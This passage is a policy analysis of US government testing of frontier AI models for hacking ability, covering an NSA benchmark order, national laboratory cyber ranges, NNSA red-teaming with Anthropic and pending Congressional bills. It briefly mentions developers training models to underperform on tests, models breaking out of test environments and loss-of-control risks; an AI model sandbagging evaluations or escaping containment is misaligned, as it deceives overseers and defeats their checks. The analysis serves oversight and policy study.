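Christopher Koopman, who heads the Abundance Institute, objected on the day of the signing that only part of the process is voluntary. He wrote that a developer can decline to hand over a model but cannot refuse the NSA's label, or see or contest the test behind it. The order attaches no penalty to the label, but customers, insurers or other agencies might treat a model differently if they learned it was covered.

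*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, a think tank critical of Trump, goes further. It bases its case on what happened before the framework was ready. On 12 June, the Commerce Department's export controls forced Anthropic to withdraw Mythos and Fable from the public. On 26 June, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners and said publicly that the government had asked it to. OpenAI released the model broadly in July, after the administration had reportedly approved the release.

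Another department imposed the export controls under other powers, which shows that the government can stop a release without the framework. The OpenAI case is better evidence of how voluntary the framework is, because the company had planned an open launch and changed it at the government's request, two weeks after seeing what happened to a competitor. Neither episode shows what the NSA does with a model once it has one.

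Cairncross defended the looser arrangement at the Black Hat security conference in August, saying that a regulatory regime would be "obsolete 48 hours after" it had gone through the necessary process, and that government and companies needed a flexible structure for exchanging information. Models improve every few months, which is a fair reason to avoid fixing a cyber threshold in law but a weaker reason for not publishing the threshold's purpose or the procedure for applying it.

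The NSA's influence may also extend beyond the order. On 6 December 2026, *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reported on secret efforts by the agency to slow AI down amid alarm over encryption, and compared them to a secret regulatory regime. Breaking encryption is partly a mathematical skill that a range trial would measure poorly, so an agency worried about it would need other tests as well.

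### Is there a range behind the benchmark?

The order requires a benchmark, which could be either a set of separate puzzles, like the four cyber benchmarks that NIST's centre combined in its July chart, or a range trial, such as an end-to-end intrusion on a copy of a military network. The National Cyber Range Complex already makes such copies, so the defence department would not have to build one from nothing. But there is no public record that the NSA has used the complex, or any other range, to test a frontier model.

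The NSA's experimental use of Mythos is the closest thing to a cyber range test. Current and former officials told the *New York Times* in August that the agency was using the model to test the defences of American military networks. They said it was also evaluating how well Mythos could find weaknesses in networks belonging to China, Russia, North Korea and Iran. This second use tests the model's hacking ability, perhaps more realistically than any range does, but the officials did not describe an isolated network or a scored attack. Parts of the agency also lost access to a later version, Mythos 5, during the export control dispute.

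News from the autumn is mostly about using AI rather than testing it. Army Cyber Command has mapped out an entire defensive team of AI agents, according to *ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations* (2026). The Army also plans to use frontier models to check the security of software that companies want to sell to it, as Mitchell (2026) reported in *As Project Gatekeeper goes live, Army plans integration with frontier AI models*. In November, NATO staff built and ran AI agents during an exercise with help from OpenAI, according to Tucker (2026) in *OpenAI gives NATO access to most advanced cybersecurity AI*. Such an exercise can teach officers a good deal about what agents can do, but without repeated attempts and fixed scoring, its results cannot be compared with the next model's.

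Booz Allen, a defence contractor, has published something closer to a range trial. *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) ranks American and Chinese models by how far they get through a seven-stage attack, from scanning the target to taking control of its whole domain. It reports that a leading model completed every stage on its own against "a real network". Booz Allen sells cyber services to the government and argues for faster spending on them, so it has an interest in alarming results. But it makes a good point that testing a model in isolation understates the danger, which comes from the model together with its tools and the software that runs it. If the NSA's benchmark measures only the model, the score could understate the danger of a system built around a model just below the threshold.

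### Gaps in the order

The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, appeared on 9 July, before the framework was finished. Its analysts identified these gaps:

- The order does not define a covered frontier model. The departments had until August to settle on a threshold, but any definition they reached is secret.
- It provides no new money. The analysts' example is a clearinghouse for software flaws found with AI, for which the Treasury had not specifically requested funds for 2027. The benchmark also has to compete for existing budgets.
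- It is unclear which organisations should do the technical work, such as developing the benchmark, and with what resources.
- Coverage depends on developers' goodwill and on the criteria. A major developer might decline, or a narrow definition might miss a dangerous model. The exclusion of open-weight models has since made a gap of this sort certain.
- The review might be too short to find the risks.
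- Federal systems would hold sensitive details about many companies' models in one place, which would make them an attractive target for spies and criminals.

The analysts also warned that participating developers might face probing questions about their models' design, training data and red-team results. In exchange, they might get closer help with security. Both possibilities give developers a reason to wait and see how the government treats the first companies to take part.

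Because a range costs more to build and run than a set of puzzles, an unfunded order favours the cheaper kind of benchmark.

### One agency as author and judge of the standard

Mingyan Liu raises a different objection in the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (9 October 2026). The NSA's director both sets the standard and decides whether a model meets it. Liu argues that this concentrates authority without any outside validation, so nobody with the right expertise could catch a mistake. A threshold set too high would let a dangerous model through, while one set too low would hold up harmless models.

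Two other departments help to build the benchmark, and the order requires the director to consult several officials before making a determination, but he can disregard their advice. The NSA also has a stake in the outcome, which strengthens Liu's objection. The label prompts a developer to offer early access, and Kosiba has made clear that his agency wants access to everything, so even an honest director might lean towards a low threshold.

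Liu proposes that the defence department appoint federally funded research and development centres as assessors. These are organisations that universities or other outside bodies run for a government sponsor, and most of the DOE's national laboratories have the same status. Liu names four candidates that already work on AI and cybersecurity:

- MITRE's National Security Engineering Center
- the Center for Communications and Computing at the Institute for Defense Analyses
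- MIT Lincoln Laboratory
- the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University

An assessor would act as an intermediary between the developers and the agencies that decide. Cleared officials would still make the final decision, much as they do in FedRAMP, the government's programme for approving cloud services. The centres do not depend on money from the developers whose models they would assess, because their sponsors restrict outside work. Liu concedes that an extra step takes time and resources, but considers this manageable because the centres already have defence contracts, secure buildings and technical staff.

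The proposal deals better with mistakes than with bias. A second team could rerun the tests, question the scoring and notice that a model had failed for a trivial reason, such as a refusal early in an attack. The team would be independent of the developers but not of the defence department, which pays for much of the centres' work. Liu counts the centres' existing relationships with the benchmarking agencies as an advantage, but those relationships would also make it awkward for the centres to contradict the NSA. The second review would also use up time in a period that is already short.

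Liu also wants NIST, in consultation with the NSA and CISA, to publish criteria for choosing trusted partners based on what an organisation does. At present, a utility that is left out cannot tell whether it failed a requirement or lacked connections in Washington.

There are good reasons to keep the tests themselves secret. A developer that had seen the tasks could train a model to do well on them, or to do badly and so avoid the label. Realistic tasks might also draw on software flaws and intrusion methods that the NSA knows about but its adversaries don't. Detailed results could show criminals which model to use.

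These reasons apply to the tasks and the detailed results, but hardly to the rules, such as how to ask for a determination, how long an answer takes, who protects the developer's secrets and how a company can dispute a decision. Liu's proposal would keep the benchmark classified but make the partner criteria public. The threshold is a harder case because developers need a rough idea of where it lies to know when to come forward, but a precise figure would help them stay just below it.

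## What can the US national laboratories already test?

Some of the Department of Energy's (DOE) seventeen national laboratories already have targets that an agency could use to test whether a model can attack a power network or a waterworks. So far, laboratory staff have mostly tested whether models give away nuclear knowledge and whether AI tools for the electricity grid can withstand an attack. Researchers at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL) have had a model attack a copy of a water treatment plant. But there is no public record of a laboratory testing an unreleased frontier model in a scored trial on a cyber range.

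| Facility or project | What staff test there | Equipment | Users | Does a model attack a network? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NNSA's work with Anthropic | Whether a model gives away nuclear weapons knowledge | A top secret computing environment | NNSA staff | No |
| Venado, Los Alamos | Nothing announced; scientists use OpenAI's models for research | A supercomputer on a classified network | Researchers at the three NNSA laboratories | No public record of it |
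| Mjölnir, Livermore | How well a model withstands attack | A platform that accepts uploaded models | Energy companies, their suppliers and researchers | No, the model is the target |
| Stormbreaker, Livermore | What language models and agents can do in power systems | Adjustable test environments | Much the same groups | It could, but no results are public |
| Control Environment Laboratory Resource, PNNL | Defences against known attacks | A working model of a water treatment plant | PNNL staff, for the cybersecurity agency CISA | Yes, in 2025 |
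| ARIES Cyber Range, National Laboratory of the Rockies | Energy systems and the AI tools that protect them | Simulated networks linked to real devices | Laboratory staff and partners such as utilities | Probably |
| STAISYS, Sandia | AI built into energy systems | Emulated energy systems, in development | Sandia's project team | No, the AI belongs to the system under attack |

### The agreement between DOE and Commerce

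In the summer of 2024, the Department of Energy (DOE) and the Commerce Department divided responsibility for testing AI models in a *Memorandum of Understanding*. DOE leads classified and unclassified evaluations for nuclear and radiological threats, and also tests for chemical and biological ones. Commerce, through what was then the AI Safety Institute at NIST, leads unclassified evaluations for most other dangers, including cyberattacks. The memorandum does not assign classified cyber tests to either department, and President Biden gave them to the NSA two months later.

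Commerce also leads talks with AI companies about model access on behalf of both departments, so a laboratory that wanted an unreleased model for a range trial would normally go through NIST's centre. This was not the only route, since the NNSA, the part of DOE responsible for nuclear weapons, was already working directly with Anthropic.

In return, DOE agreed to tell Commerce which testbeds were available, including large supercomputers and "classified cloud-based testbeds", and to make its "best effort" to meet requests for time on them. Commerce staff could use the classified testbeds only if they had security clearances and a need to know. Testers could run a model against a copy of a secret network in a classified cloud, but they would still need the copy itself.

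DOE has testbeds for open, controlled and classified information, and says it has made them available to several government agencies. It is also collaborating on red-teaming for risks that include cyber security, but has not published the results.

The agreement's terms are weak. It creates no legal obligations, transfers no money, and lets either department leave with 30 days' notice. The five-year agreement expires in 2029 and rests partly on Biden's 2023 order on AI, which has since been revoked. Cooperation did continue for a while after the signing, and ten laboratories joined the TRAINS taskforce in November 2024.

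### Nuclear weapons knowledge

The NNSA leads the government's tests of frontier models for nuclear and radiological risk, according to the Department of Energy's national security web page *AI*. The best documented of these tests began in April 2024, when NNSA staff started red-teaming Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet to see whether it would share dangerous nuclear information. They then tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, in a pilot due to run until February 2025. Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024) reports that Anthropic believed this was the first use of a frontier model in a top secret environment. Anthropic did not disclose the findings. It had released Claude 3.5 Sonnet to the public in June 2024, so at least part of the pilot took place after the release.

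After a year of red-teaming with Anthropic, NNSA staff listed signs that distinguish a worrying conversation about weapons from a harmless one about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. They kept the list at a level of security classification that let them share it with the company. Anthropic used it to build a classifier, a program that labels conversations much as a spam filter labels email. To check the classifier without exposing nuclear secrets or users' conversations, Anthropic turned example prompts from the NNSA into hundreds of artificial ones, ran the classifier on them and sent the results to NNSA staff, who checked the labels. The two sides then repeated the cycle.

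In preliminary tests, the classifier caught 94.8 per cent of the weapons queries, raised no false alarms and labelled 96.2 per cent of all prompts correctly. These figures imply that about 73 per cent of the prompts were weapons queries (0.038 ÷ 0.052), whereas such queries are rare in real traffic. The test therefore measured missed queries better than false alarms. For example, if there were 300 prompts, about 80 were harmless, and finding no false alarms among them is compatible with an actual false-alarm rate of up to about 3.7 per cent.

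The classifier did raise false alarms once Anthropic switched it on for part of Claude's traffic. Events in the Middle East led people to ask about nuclear weapons, and the classifier flagged some conversations that were only about the news. A second tool, which reviews several flagged conversations together, cleared them. The classifier also caught Anthropic's red-teamers, who did not know it was running.

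Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute and a specialist in nuclear safety, calls the arrangement security theatre. She argues that a language model is only as good as its training data, so if Claude never saw nuclear secrets, the classifier has nothing to protect. This is a fair objection to treating the classifier as proof of safety, but a less convincing one to the tests themselves. A model might combine public facts into something useful to a weapon builder, and only someone who knows the secrets can tell whether it has.

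### OpenAI's models on Venado

The Los Alamos supercomputer Venado runs OpenAI's models on a classified network and also serves researchers at Livermore and Sandia. NNSA (2025) describes it as the 19th fastest in the world, with 2,560 of Nvidia's Grace Hopper chips. The Albuquerque Journal reported that up to 15,000 scientists associated with DOE's laboratories would have access to the models.

The scientists are using the models for research, not testing them. One of their subjects is safeguards against biological threats.

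Someone would have to connect Venado to a target network before it could host a model in a range trial, and neither Los Alamos nor OpenAI has announced a plan to do that. The developer might also consent to less for a test than for research, since agreeing to let physicists use a released model does not mean agreeing to hand over an unreleased one with its safeguards removed.

### Livermore's two testbeds

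Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California built both of its new testbeds with CESER, the Department of Energy's office for energy cybersecurity. The testbeds are part of a programme called AI-FORTS. The department's *Artificial Intelligence For Operationally Resilient Technologies and Systems* divides the programme's work into defending energy systems against attackers who use AI, using AI to defend those systems, and protecting the AI systems themselves.

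Mjölnir, the testbed that attacks uploaded models, launched in April 2026 to protect AI that helps run or plan an electricity grid. According to the Department of Energy's *CESER and Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory Launch AI Testbed* (2026), the results show how likely a model is to behave incorrectly or unsafely or to expose private data, and how it performs when something else has failed or an attacker has got in. Users can watch the effects of each attack and compare several models on the same measures.

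Suppose a utility is choosing between two models that forecast the next day's demand for electricity. An attacker might make a forecast badly wrong by altering a few meter readings too slightly for any operator to notice. Or the attacker might question a model until it revealed details of the customers in its training data. The utility would want to know which model is harder to attack in these ways, and by how much.

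Mjölnir is open to utilities, grid operators, technology suppliers, laboratories, research institutions and "other qualified organizations". FedScoop's *DOE launches AI testbed to evaluate models for energy operations* describes the launch in the context of attempts to steal from AI companies and to attack the software they depend on. The upload requirement limits what outsiders can test. A utility can upload a model it built or downloaded, but it would need the developer's help to test Claude or GPT in the same way because it does not have their weights.

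Stormbreaker followed in July 2026 and extends Mjölnir to language models and agents used in power systems and other operational technology (computers that run physical equipment). It is more like a cyber range than Mjölnir is, because its users can study what an attacker might do with an agent as well as how an agent might help a defender.

The testbed's designers start from a weakness of ordinary benchmarks, which give different models the same fixed tasks. This makes the comparison fair but varies only the model. The Department of Energy's *CESER Releases New Testbed to Advance LLM and Agentic AI Evaluation* (2026) lists the other factors that affect the result as the system's standing instructions, the user's prompts, any guidance on particular skills, the tools available and the agent's environment. An agent that fails with one set of tools may succeed with another, much as models on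 UK AISI's range got further when McFadyen and colleagues gave them more tokens.

Stormbreaker offers two methods for dealing with this. In "configuration transfer", the user changes one or more of these components, keeps the rest the same, and measures the difference. For example, a tester might have the same agent attack the same substation twice, first with general-purpose tools and then with tools made for industrial equipment. If the agent got much further the second time, the tester would know that it had failed earlier mostly because it lacked the right tools.

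In "limit discovery", testers make a scenario progressively harder to find the point at which the model fails. They could begin with a small, open network, then add a barrier between the office computers and the control system, then unfamiliar equipment, and finally an active defender. Unlike a fixed set of puzzles, such a scenario remains informative for as long as testers can think of ways to make it harder. To compare two models, though, they would have to add the same difficulties in the same order.

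If each of the six components, including the model itself, has three options, there are 729 combinations, and testing each one five times would take 3,645 runs. That would be expensive, so users will have to choose which combinations to test, and a careless choice could leave out a dangerous one.

DOE has not published results from either testbed or announced that any frontier developer has supplied a model for Stormbreaker. It also has not described Stormbreaker's equipment, so it is unclear whether an agent there faces real controllers, simulated ones or both. Organisations that want a demonstration can write to the AI-FORTS programme.

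### Sites with industrial equipment

PNNL, in Washington State, provides the clearest case of a frontier company's AI model attacking a target at a national laboratory. The laboratory manages part of CISA's Control Environment Laboratory Resource, a set of working models of industrial plants. In the summer of 2025, its researchers used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 to attack the model water treatment plant.

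Their purpose was to help defenders. After a real attack, a company often receives only a written account of what happened, and specialists must rebuild the attack before they can check whether new defences would stop it. According to PNNL's *Generative AI Speeds up Cybersecurity Defenses* (2026), rebuilding a sophisticated attack takes weeks and costs tens of thousands of dollars. The team, led by the data scientist Loc Truong, built an agent called ALOHA on top of Claude to do most of this work. A person describes the attack in plain English. ALOHA works out the steps, runs them against the target using existing attack-simulation software, and corrects its errors. After the defenders strengthen the system, ALOHA attacks it again.

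The attack on the water plant had more than 100 steps. The work took three hours, and PNNL estimates it would otherwise have taken several weeks. Anthropic's *Experimenting with AI to defend critical infrastructure* reports that in one run, a tool the researchers had supplied to bypass a Windows security feature failed, and Claude switched to a different known method without help.

This was an attack on a realistic industrial target, but it was not a range trial. People chose the attack and described it in advance, so the agent did not have to find a route, and some of its tools were ready-made. The researchers measured time saved but did not publish a completion rate over repeated attempts, and they estimated the human effort instead of timing it. The model was also a commercial product that Anthropic no longer counts among its frontier models. A team could run a range trial on the same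 plant by giving the agent only a foothold and a goal, and by resetting the equipment between attempts. It is not public where Claude was running, which would matter if the plant were a copy of a secret one.

The PNNL team hopes to release ALOHA as open-source software, according to AFCEA's *AI Reinvents Complex Cyber Attack Replication for Critical Infrastructure Protection*. That would let other defenders use it and let outsiders check how much of the work is done by Claude and how much by the surrounding software, but it would also make an attack tool publicly available.

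The National Laboratory of the Rockies (NLR) in Colorado, formerly the National Renewable Energy Laboratory, has the ARIES Cyber Range, which combines simulated networks with connections to real energy devices. NLR's *Security of Artificial Intelligence* describes using the range to red-team AI models in isolation. In one project there, the targets of the tests are AI tools that detect attacks on groups of small power sources such as solar installations.

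The laboratory also studies AI as the attacker. NLR's *Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* describes red-teaming to learn how people could use models to scan networks, find devices and create attacks that adapt to operational technology. In its Cyber-GOAT project, the laboratory is developing an AI tool that would carry out such tests by itself, based on real attacks. The laboratory says the range supports much of its AI work, so some of these experiments probably take place there. It does not name the models or give scores.

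Idaho National Laboratory is mainly concerned with AI that grid operators install themselves. Its TAIGR initiative looks for risks in grid software that predicts outages and suggests what operators should do (Huffman, 2025). Bad advice from a model can cause a blackout even without a cyberattack. The laboratory also has the staff for more aggressive work. Tudor (2025) told a House subcommittee in *Securing America's Energy Infrastructure* that its national and homeland security directorate has nearly 900 people.

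CESER is funding four projects at Sandia, in New Mexico, three of them on detecting or responding to attacks. The fourth, STAISYS, will build emulated energy systems that contain AI and simulate attacks on them. Sandia National Laboratories' *Multiple teams receive funding to protect energy infrastructure against AI-enabled threats* says the team will design experiments at scale and calculate the uncertainty in their results. Published range trials, some with as few as five runs per model, could benefit from the same methods. The emulated systems might also be used to test how well a model can attack them, although Sandia has not announced such a use.

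### Does cyber testing need a laboratory as nuclear testing does?

Anthropic needed the NNSA for the nuclear work because its own staff could not reliably judge how dangerous Claude's answers about nuclear weapons were, and the people who could judge were not free to explain their judgments. Equipment mattered much less, because a red-teamer can question a model from a computer in a secure room.

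Cyber testing is different in this respect. If an agent's goal is to copy a database, any competent engineer can check whether it did. Many people outside government know how to break into networks, and companies and universities already build ranges. The nuclear precedent therefore does little to show that tests on ordinary office networks need a national laboratory.

The case for testing at a national laboratory is stronger for two kinds of target. One is a copy of a secret network, whose layout is classified, so testers need clearances to see it. The other is industrial plant, where the obstacle is getting the equipment and specialist experience rather than secrecy. Anthropic says of its water plant experiment with PNNL that the laboratory had a more realistic test environment than an AI company could have got for itself, and that neither partner could have done the experiment alone. Both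 partners benefit from saying this, but it is plausible for a facility as large as a waterworks.

Other researchers can also test agents on smaller industrial targets. *PLCBench* (2026) connects AI agents to real programmable logic controllers, the small computers that run pumps and valves, which in turn control a physical process. The paper points out that a controller can accept an agent's command without any lasting physical effect, for instance because its own program overwrites the command. Testers who looked only at network traffic would count that as a success. Keppler, Gstür and Hagenmeyer at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology in Germany built CritBench, which tests agents in digital electricity substations, and tried five models on it, including some from OpenAI's GPT-5 family. A national laboratory's advantage is therefore scale and experience with real plants, and it shrinks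 as others buy the same controllers.

In the nuclear work, NNSA staff turned secret knowledge into a list that Anthropic could use without learning the secrets. That method would be worth copying even where a laboratory is not essential. The NSA might do something similar for cyber tests by describing, in general terms, which features of real networks most often stop intruders. Builders of unclassified ranges could then add those features without knowing where the agency had seen them.

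### The Genesis Mission and its security risks

The Genesis Mission, which Trump launched by executive order, is increasing collaboration between the laboratories and AI companies, including Anthropic. The Department of Energy's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024, since updated) describes the mission as combining the laboratories' supercomputers, scientific data and AI into one system to speed up research.

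Most of the announced work is science and engineering. *Los Alamos, Sandia to work on AI projects for Trump's Genesis Mission* (Horwath, 2026) reports that the two laboratories will lead 13 projects in the $5 billion programme, on subjects such as fusion, nuclear fuel and critical minerals. Idaho National Laboratory (2026) is working with Nvidia to get commercial reactors built in years instead of decades. DOE has also offered $293 million in competitive funding for 26 challenges, one of which includes the cybersecurity of AI-driven tools. This could pay for more work like Mjölnir. So far, the mission has helped range trials mainly indirectly, by adding computers and getting more developers used to working with the laboratories. The announced work does not include a target network for frontier models.

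Closer ties also give spies new ways in. In *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs’ AI Partnerships*, Jacob Wentz of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, accepts that the partnerships could strengthen American defences but sees several dangers. Unreleased model weights are valuable to a rival country that is short of computing power. Data will also pass between organisations with uneven security, so a thief might get what they want from a poorly defended partner without breaching a weapons laboratory. Nuclear weapons systems are on closed networks, but much of the surrounding research is not, and Wentz warns that even closed networks are not immune to attack.

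Wentz's most serious worry is that if a foreign agency broke into a laboratory's computers to steal a commercial model, American officials might mistake the theft for reconnaissance of the nuclear arsenal. They might then respond far more harshly than they would to ordinary industrial espionage. Fear of such a response could deter some thieves, but the response itself could turn a theft into an international crisis. Wentz does not cite a case of this happening, so the argument rests on how easily officials could misread such an intrusion.

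The risk of theft in a range trial depends on where the model and the target are. Testing a publicly available model against an invented company on an isolated range adds little for a spy to steal. Unreleased weights on a laboratory's machines are far more valuable, particularly if several developers' models are stored together. Wentz recommends strict checks on who can join the planned American Science Cloud, a shared store of research data, and wants the most sensitive data to stay inside the laboratories. He also wants the government to treat frontier AI companies as critical infrastructure and renew a 2015 law that protects firms when they share information about cyber threats. A laboratory testing unreleased models would need further rules, such as keeping the weights off the shared research systems and deleting them when the trial ends.

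## What would lawmakers have the national laboratories do?

Members of Congress have proposed measures ranging from a testbed programme that places no duties on developers to compulsory tests run by the Department of Energy (DOE). None is law, and any bill that has not passed when the present Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse unless it is reintroduced.

In an October 2026 letter to the White House, two senators made the clearest request for the national laboratories to test how well frontier models can hack. A 2025 Senate bill would make testing by DOE compulsory, but it does not mention the laboratories, cyber ranges or hacking. The newest bills would instead put a regulator in the Commerce Department.

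| Proposal | Status | Who must submit a model | Who tests it | Penalty or power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Department of Energy AI Act (2024) | Lapsed | Nobody | DOE | None |
| TEST AI Act (2025) | Introduced, no vote | Nobody | NIST and DOE | None |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (2025) | Introduced, no vote | Developers of systems trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | DOE | A fine of at least $1 million a day |
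| FRONTIER Act, revised version (2026) | Proposed in the House | Frontier developers | Independent organisations | Government can block a dangerous model |
| MONITOR Act (2026) | Proposed in the Senate | Frontier developers | Independent organisations | No release without approval |
| SAFE AI Act (2026) | Discussion draft | Frontier developers | Government evaluators inside the companies | Civil penalties, and the commerce secretary can block a release |

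### Two bills without duties for developers

In 2024 DOE proposed a programme called Frontiers in Artificial Intelligence for Science, Security and Technology (FASST). It planned to build large AI computers, prepare the laboratories' scientific data for training, develop its own models and work on making models safe. Senators Joe Manchin and Lisa Murkowski introduced a bill in July 2024 to authorise the programme at $2.4 billion a year for five years. AGORA's *Department of Energy AI Act*, an entry in a database of AI legislation, lists risk evaluation among the bill's requirements but describes the bill as applying mainly to government. The bill would have funded DOE to test models without giving it the power to require developers to provide them. It lapsed in January 2025, and the Genesis Mission now pursues many of the same scientific aims.

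The TEST AI Act, introduced in May 2025, would have NIST and DOE set up testbeds together. Its purpose, according to the Office of Sen. Dick Durbin (2025), is to make sure the AI systems federal agencies use are trustworthy, secure and objective. A working group would have a year to produce a blueprint. NIST would have two years to develop the testbeds and demonstrate standards for measuring AI systems, and would then report to Congress. The Act's purpose would not cover an unreleased frontier model unless an agency planned to use it.

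In a statement from the Office of Sen. Jim Risch (2025), lead sponsor Ben Ray Luján said the bill would "leverage the talent of our National Laboratories". Four of the five sponsors represent states with a national laboratory (New Mexico, Illinois, Idaho and Tennessee). The same four launched a Senate National Labs Caucus, which the Office of Sen. Ben Ray Luján describes as a way to raise the laboratories' profile. Their support reflects local interests as well as a view about AI testing. CDO Magazine (2025) reported that an earlier version of the bill passed the Senate Commerce Committee but stalled before a floor vote. The new version had not moved by July 2026.

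### A compulsory programme at DOE

The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) is much tougher. Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced it in September 2025. It would give DOE 90 days to start testing "advanced" AI systems, meaning those whose training took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. A developer with 100,000 chips, each doing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, would pass that mark in about 29 days:

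10²⁶ ÷ (100,000 × 4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 million seconds.

A threshold based on the size of a training run is attractive mainly because developers can work out in advance whether a model will count. But size is a poor guide to hacking ability, and a smaller model trained specially to break into networks could fall below the threshold. Executive Order 14409 instead uses measured cyber ability, which is closer to the actual danger, but nobody knows whether the order covers a model until it has been tested. Under the bill, the energy secretary could propose a new definition, but it would take effect only if Congress approved it by joint resolution.

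The bill counts anyone who begins a training run for such a system, owns one or substantially modifies one as a developer, so the duties would apply from the start of training. Developers would have to take part in the programme and give the secretary whatever was needed for it, which could include the code, training data and weights. With the weights, DOE could test a model on a copy of a secret network. Evaluators do not need the training data for such a test, but it would help them check whether the model had already seen the range's layout.

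Nobody could release an advanced system without meeting these duties, and violators would be fined at least $1 million a day. Publishing a model's weights would count as a release, so the bill would cover the open-weight models that the White House has left out of its voluntary tests.

The bill does not require a model to pass the tests. If a model took over every machine on a range, its developer could still release it the next day, provided the developer had cooperated. The bill also sets no deadline for DOE to finish a test and does not define "participate". If officials took it to mean completing the tests, a backlog at DOE could delay a release for months. If they took it to mean signing up, a company could release a model before its first test.

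DOE would collect data on how likely each system is to cause an "adverse AI incident". The definition covers loss of control, deception of the system's operators, use as a weapon by a foreign adversary, threats to critical infrastructure, and serious harm to civil liberties, competition or the labour market. Threats to infrastructure are best suited to a range trial, perhaps on a plant like the model waterworks at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, while a range trial for harm to the labour market is hard to imagine. The bill also calls for classified tests, for red teams as skilled as sophisticated attackers and, where feasible, for assessments by third parties. The red teams would target the model itself, trying to get round its safeguards. The bill would allow DOE to run range trials but not require it to, and the secretary would choose the site.

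Each developer would get a formal report on its system. Congress would get a recommended plan for permanent federal oversight within 360 days of the bill becoming law, and an update every year. If DOE took the full 90 days to set up the programme, it would have 270 days to run the tests and use the results to write the plan. The plan would have to cover licensing and the monitoring of AI hardware. DOE would also have to develop options for controlling superintelligence, up to nationalisation. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

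Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2025) calls this a regulatory scheme in all but name and predicts that it would grow into open regulation. The description is fair, since a ban on releasing a model without taking part is already a rule. The prediction is less certain, because the sponsors say they want to gather evidence before Congress decides on permanent rules, and the seven-year limit would give a later Congress an easy way to end the program.

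The bill went to the Senate Commerce Committee on the day it was introduced, and LegisLetter's *S. 2938* still listed that as its latest action in June 2026. In September the two senators pressed congressional leaders for a vote after AI agents had broken into public websites and systems. "Industry-led evaluations are not enough," they wrote in a letter obtained by Solender (2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). House Speaker Mike Johnson signalled that the House would not act on AI before a recess that lasted until after the November election, and President Trump called the idea of AI taking over the world a hoax.

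### A regulator in the Commerce Department

In June 2026 two House members, Democrat Lori Trahan and Republican Jay Obernolte, circulated a different plan, a draft called the Great American AI Act. It would have written the testing centre at NIST into law, and DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) notes that the commerce secretary would have appointed its director. According to FPF's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, the draft covered frontier developers with revenue above $50 million and put heavier duties on those above $500 million.

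In July the two turned part of the draft into the FRONTIER Act. The bill's main requirements are independent audits, incident reports and assessments of catastrophic risk, with duties that depend on the developer's size (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). It would also override some new state laws, a provision that had been the most unpopular part of the June draft. House committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the floor by mid-September (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026).

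Pressure for stronger measures grew in the autumn. A coalition letter published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) asked the Senate for binding government standards and compulsory, independent audits. By early December, three stronger bills had been proposed. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, require evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones, and none would override stronger state laws. They differ mainly in who tests the models and what a developer needs before releasing one.

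Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive and sets no binding federal safety standards. Obernolte is not formally a sponsor of the new version. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would set up a licensing system that requires developers to get approval for each release. Both bills rely on independent organisations for the tests. Schiff had already called for "truly independent monitors within the AI companies" in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026).

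The SAFE AI Act, a draft from two Democrats and a Republican, would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal use as well as before release. This would suit range trials on an invented company's network, because the evaluators could bring a copy of the network with them and the weights could stay on the developer's computers. It would be less suitable for trials on a secret military network or a waterworks, which evaluators could hardly copy and bring along. The Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) also includes civil penalties and emergency powers to stop a model that poses a serious and immediate danger. The emergency powers would start almost at once, but most of the other measures would begin 18 months after passage, or in September 2028 if Congress passed the bill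 in March 2027.

Neither Jacobs's announcement nor the comparison by Hashim and colleagues mentions the national laboratories or cyber ranges. The sponsors are clearly concerned about cyberattacks, among other things, since Jacobs complained of models that "break out of test environments and hack other companies' systems".

Anthropic has also circulated a draft bill. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) says the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would test the models and report any such risk within 72 hours of finishing. Hashim's *Anthropic's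 weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (2026) argues that the draft is much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might make it harder to stop a dangerous release than it is now. A range trial could not easily show that a model meets the draft's threshold, because it cannot show that an attack is imminent.

The White House's task force on superintelligence has also told frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by 31 December 2026.

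### The letter from Cantwell and Rounds

Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, represents Washington State, home of Pacific Northwest National Laboratory. On 7 October 2026 she published principles for a law that would have NIST set standards and have both government and third parties test models continuously. She had earlier co-sponsored a milder bill, S. 3952, which would have given NIST's centre a basis in law and had it develop voluntary standards, according to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026).

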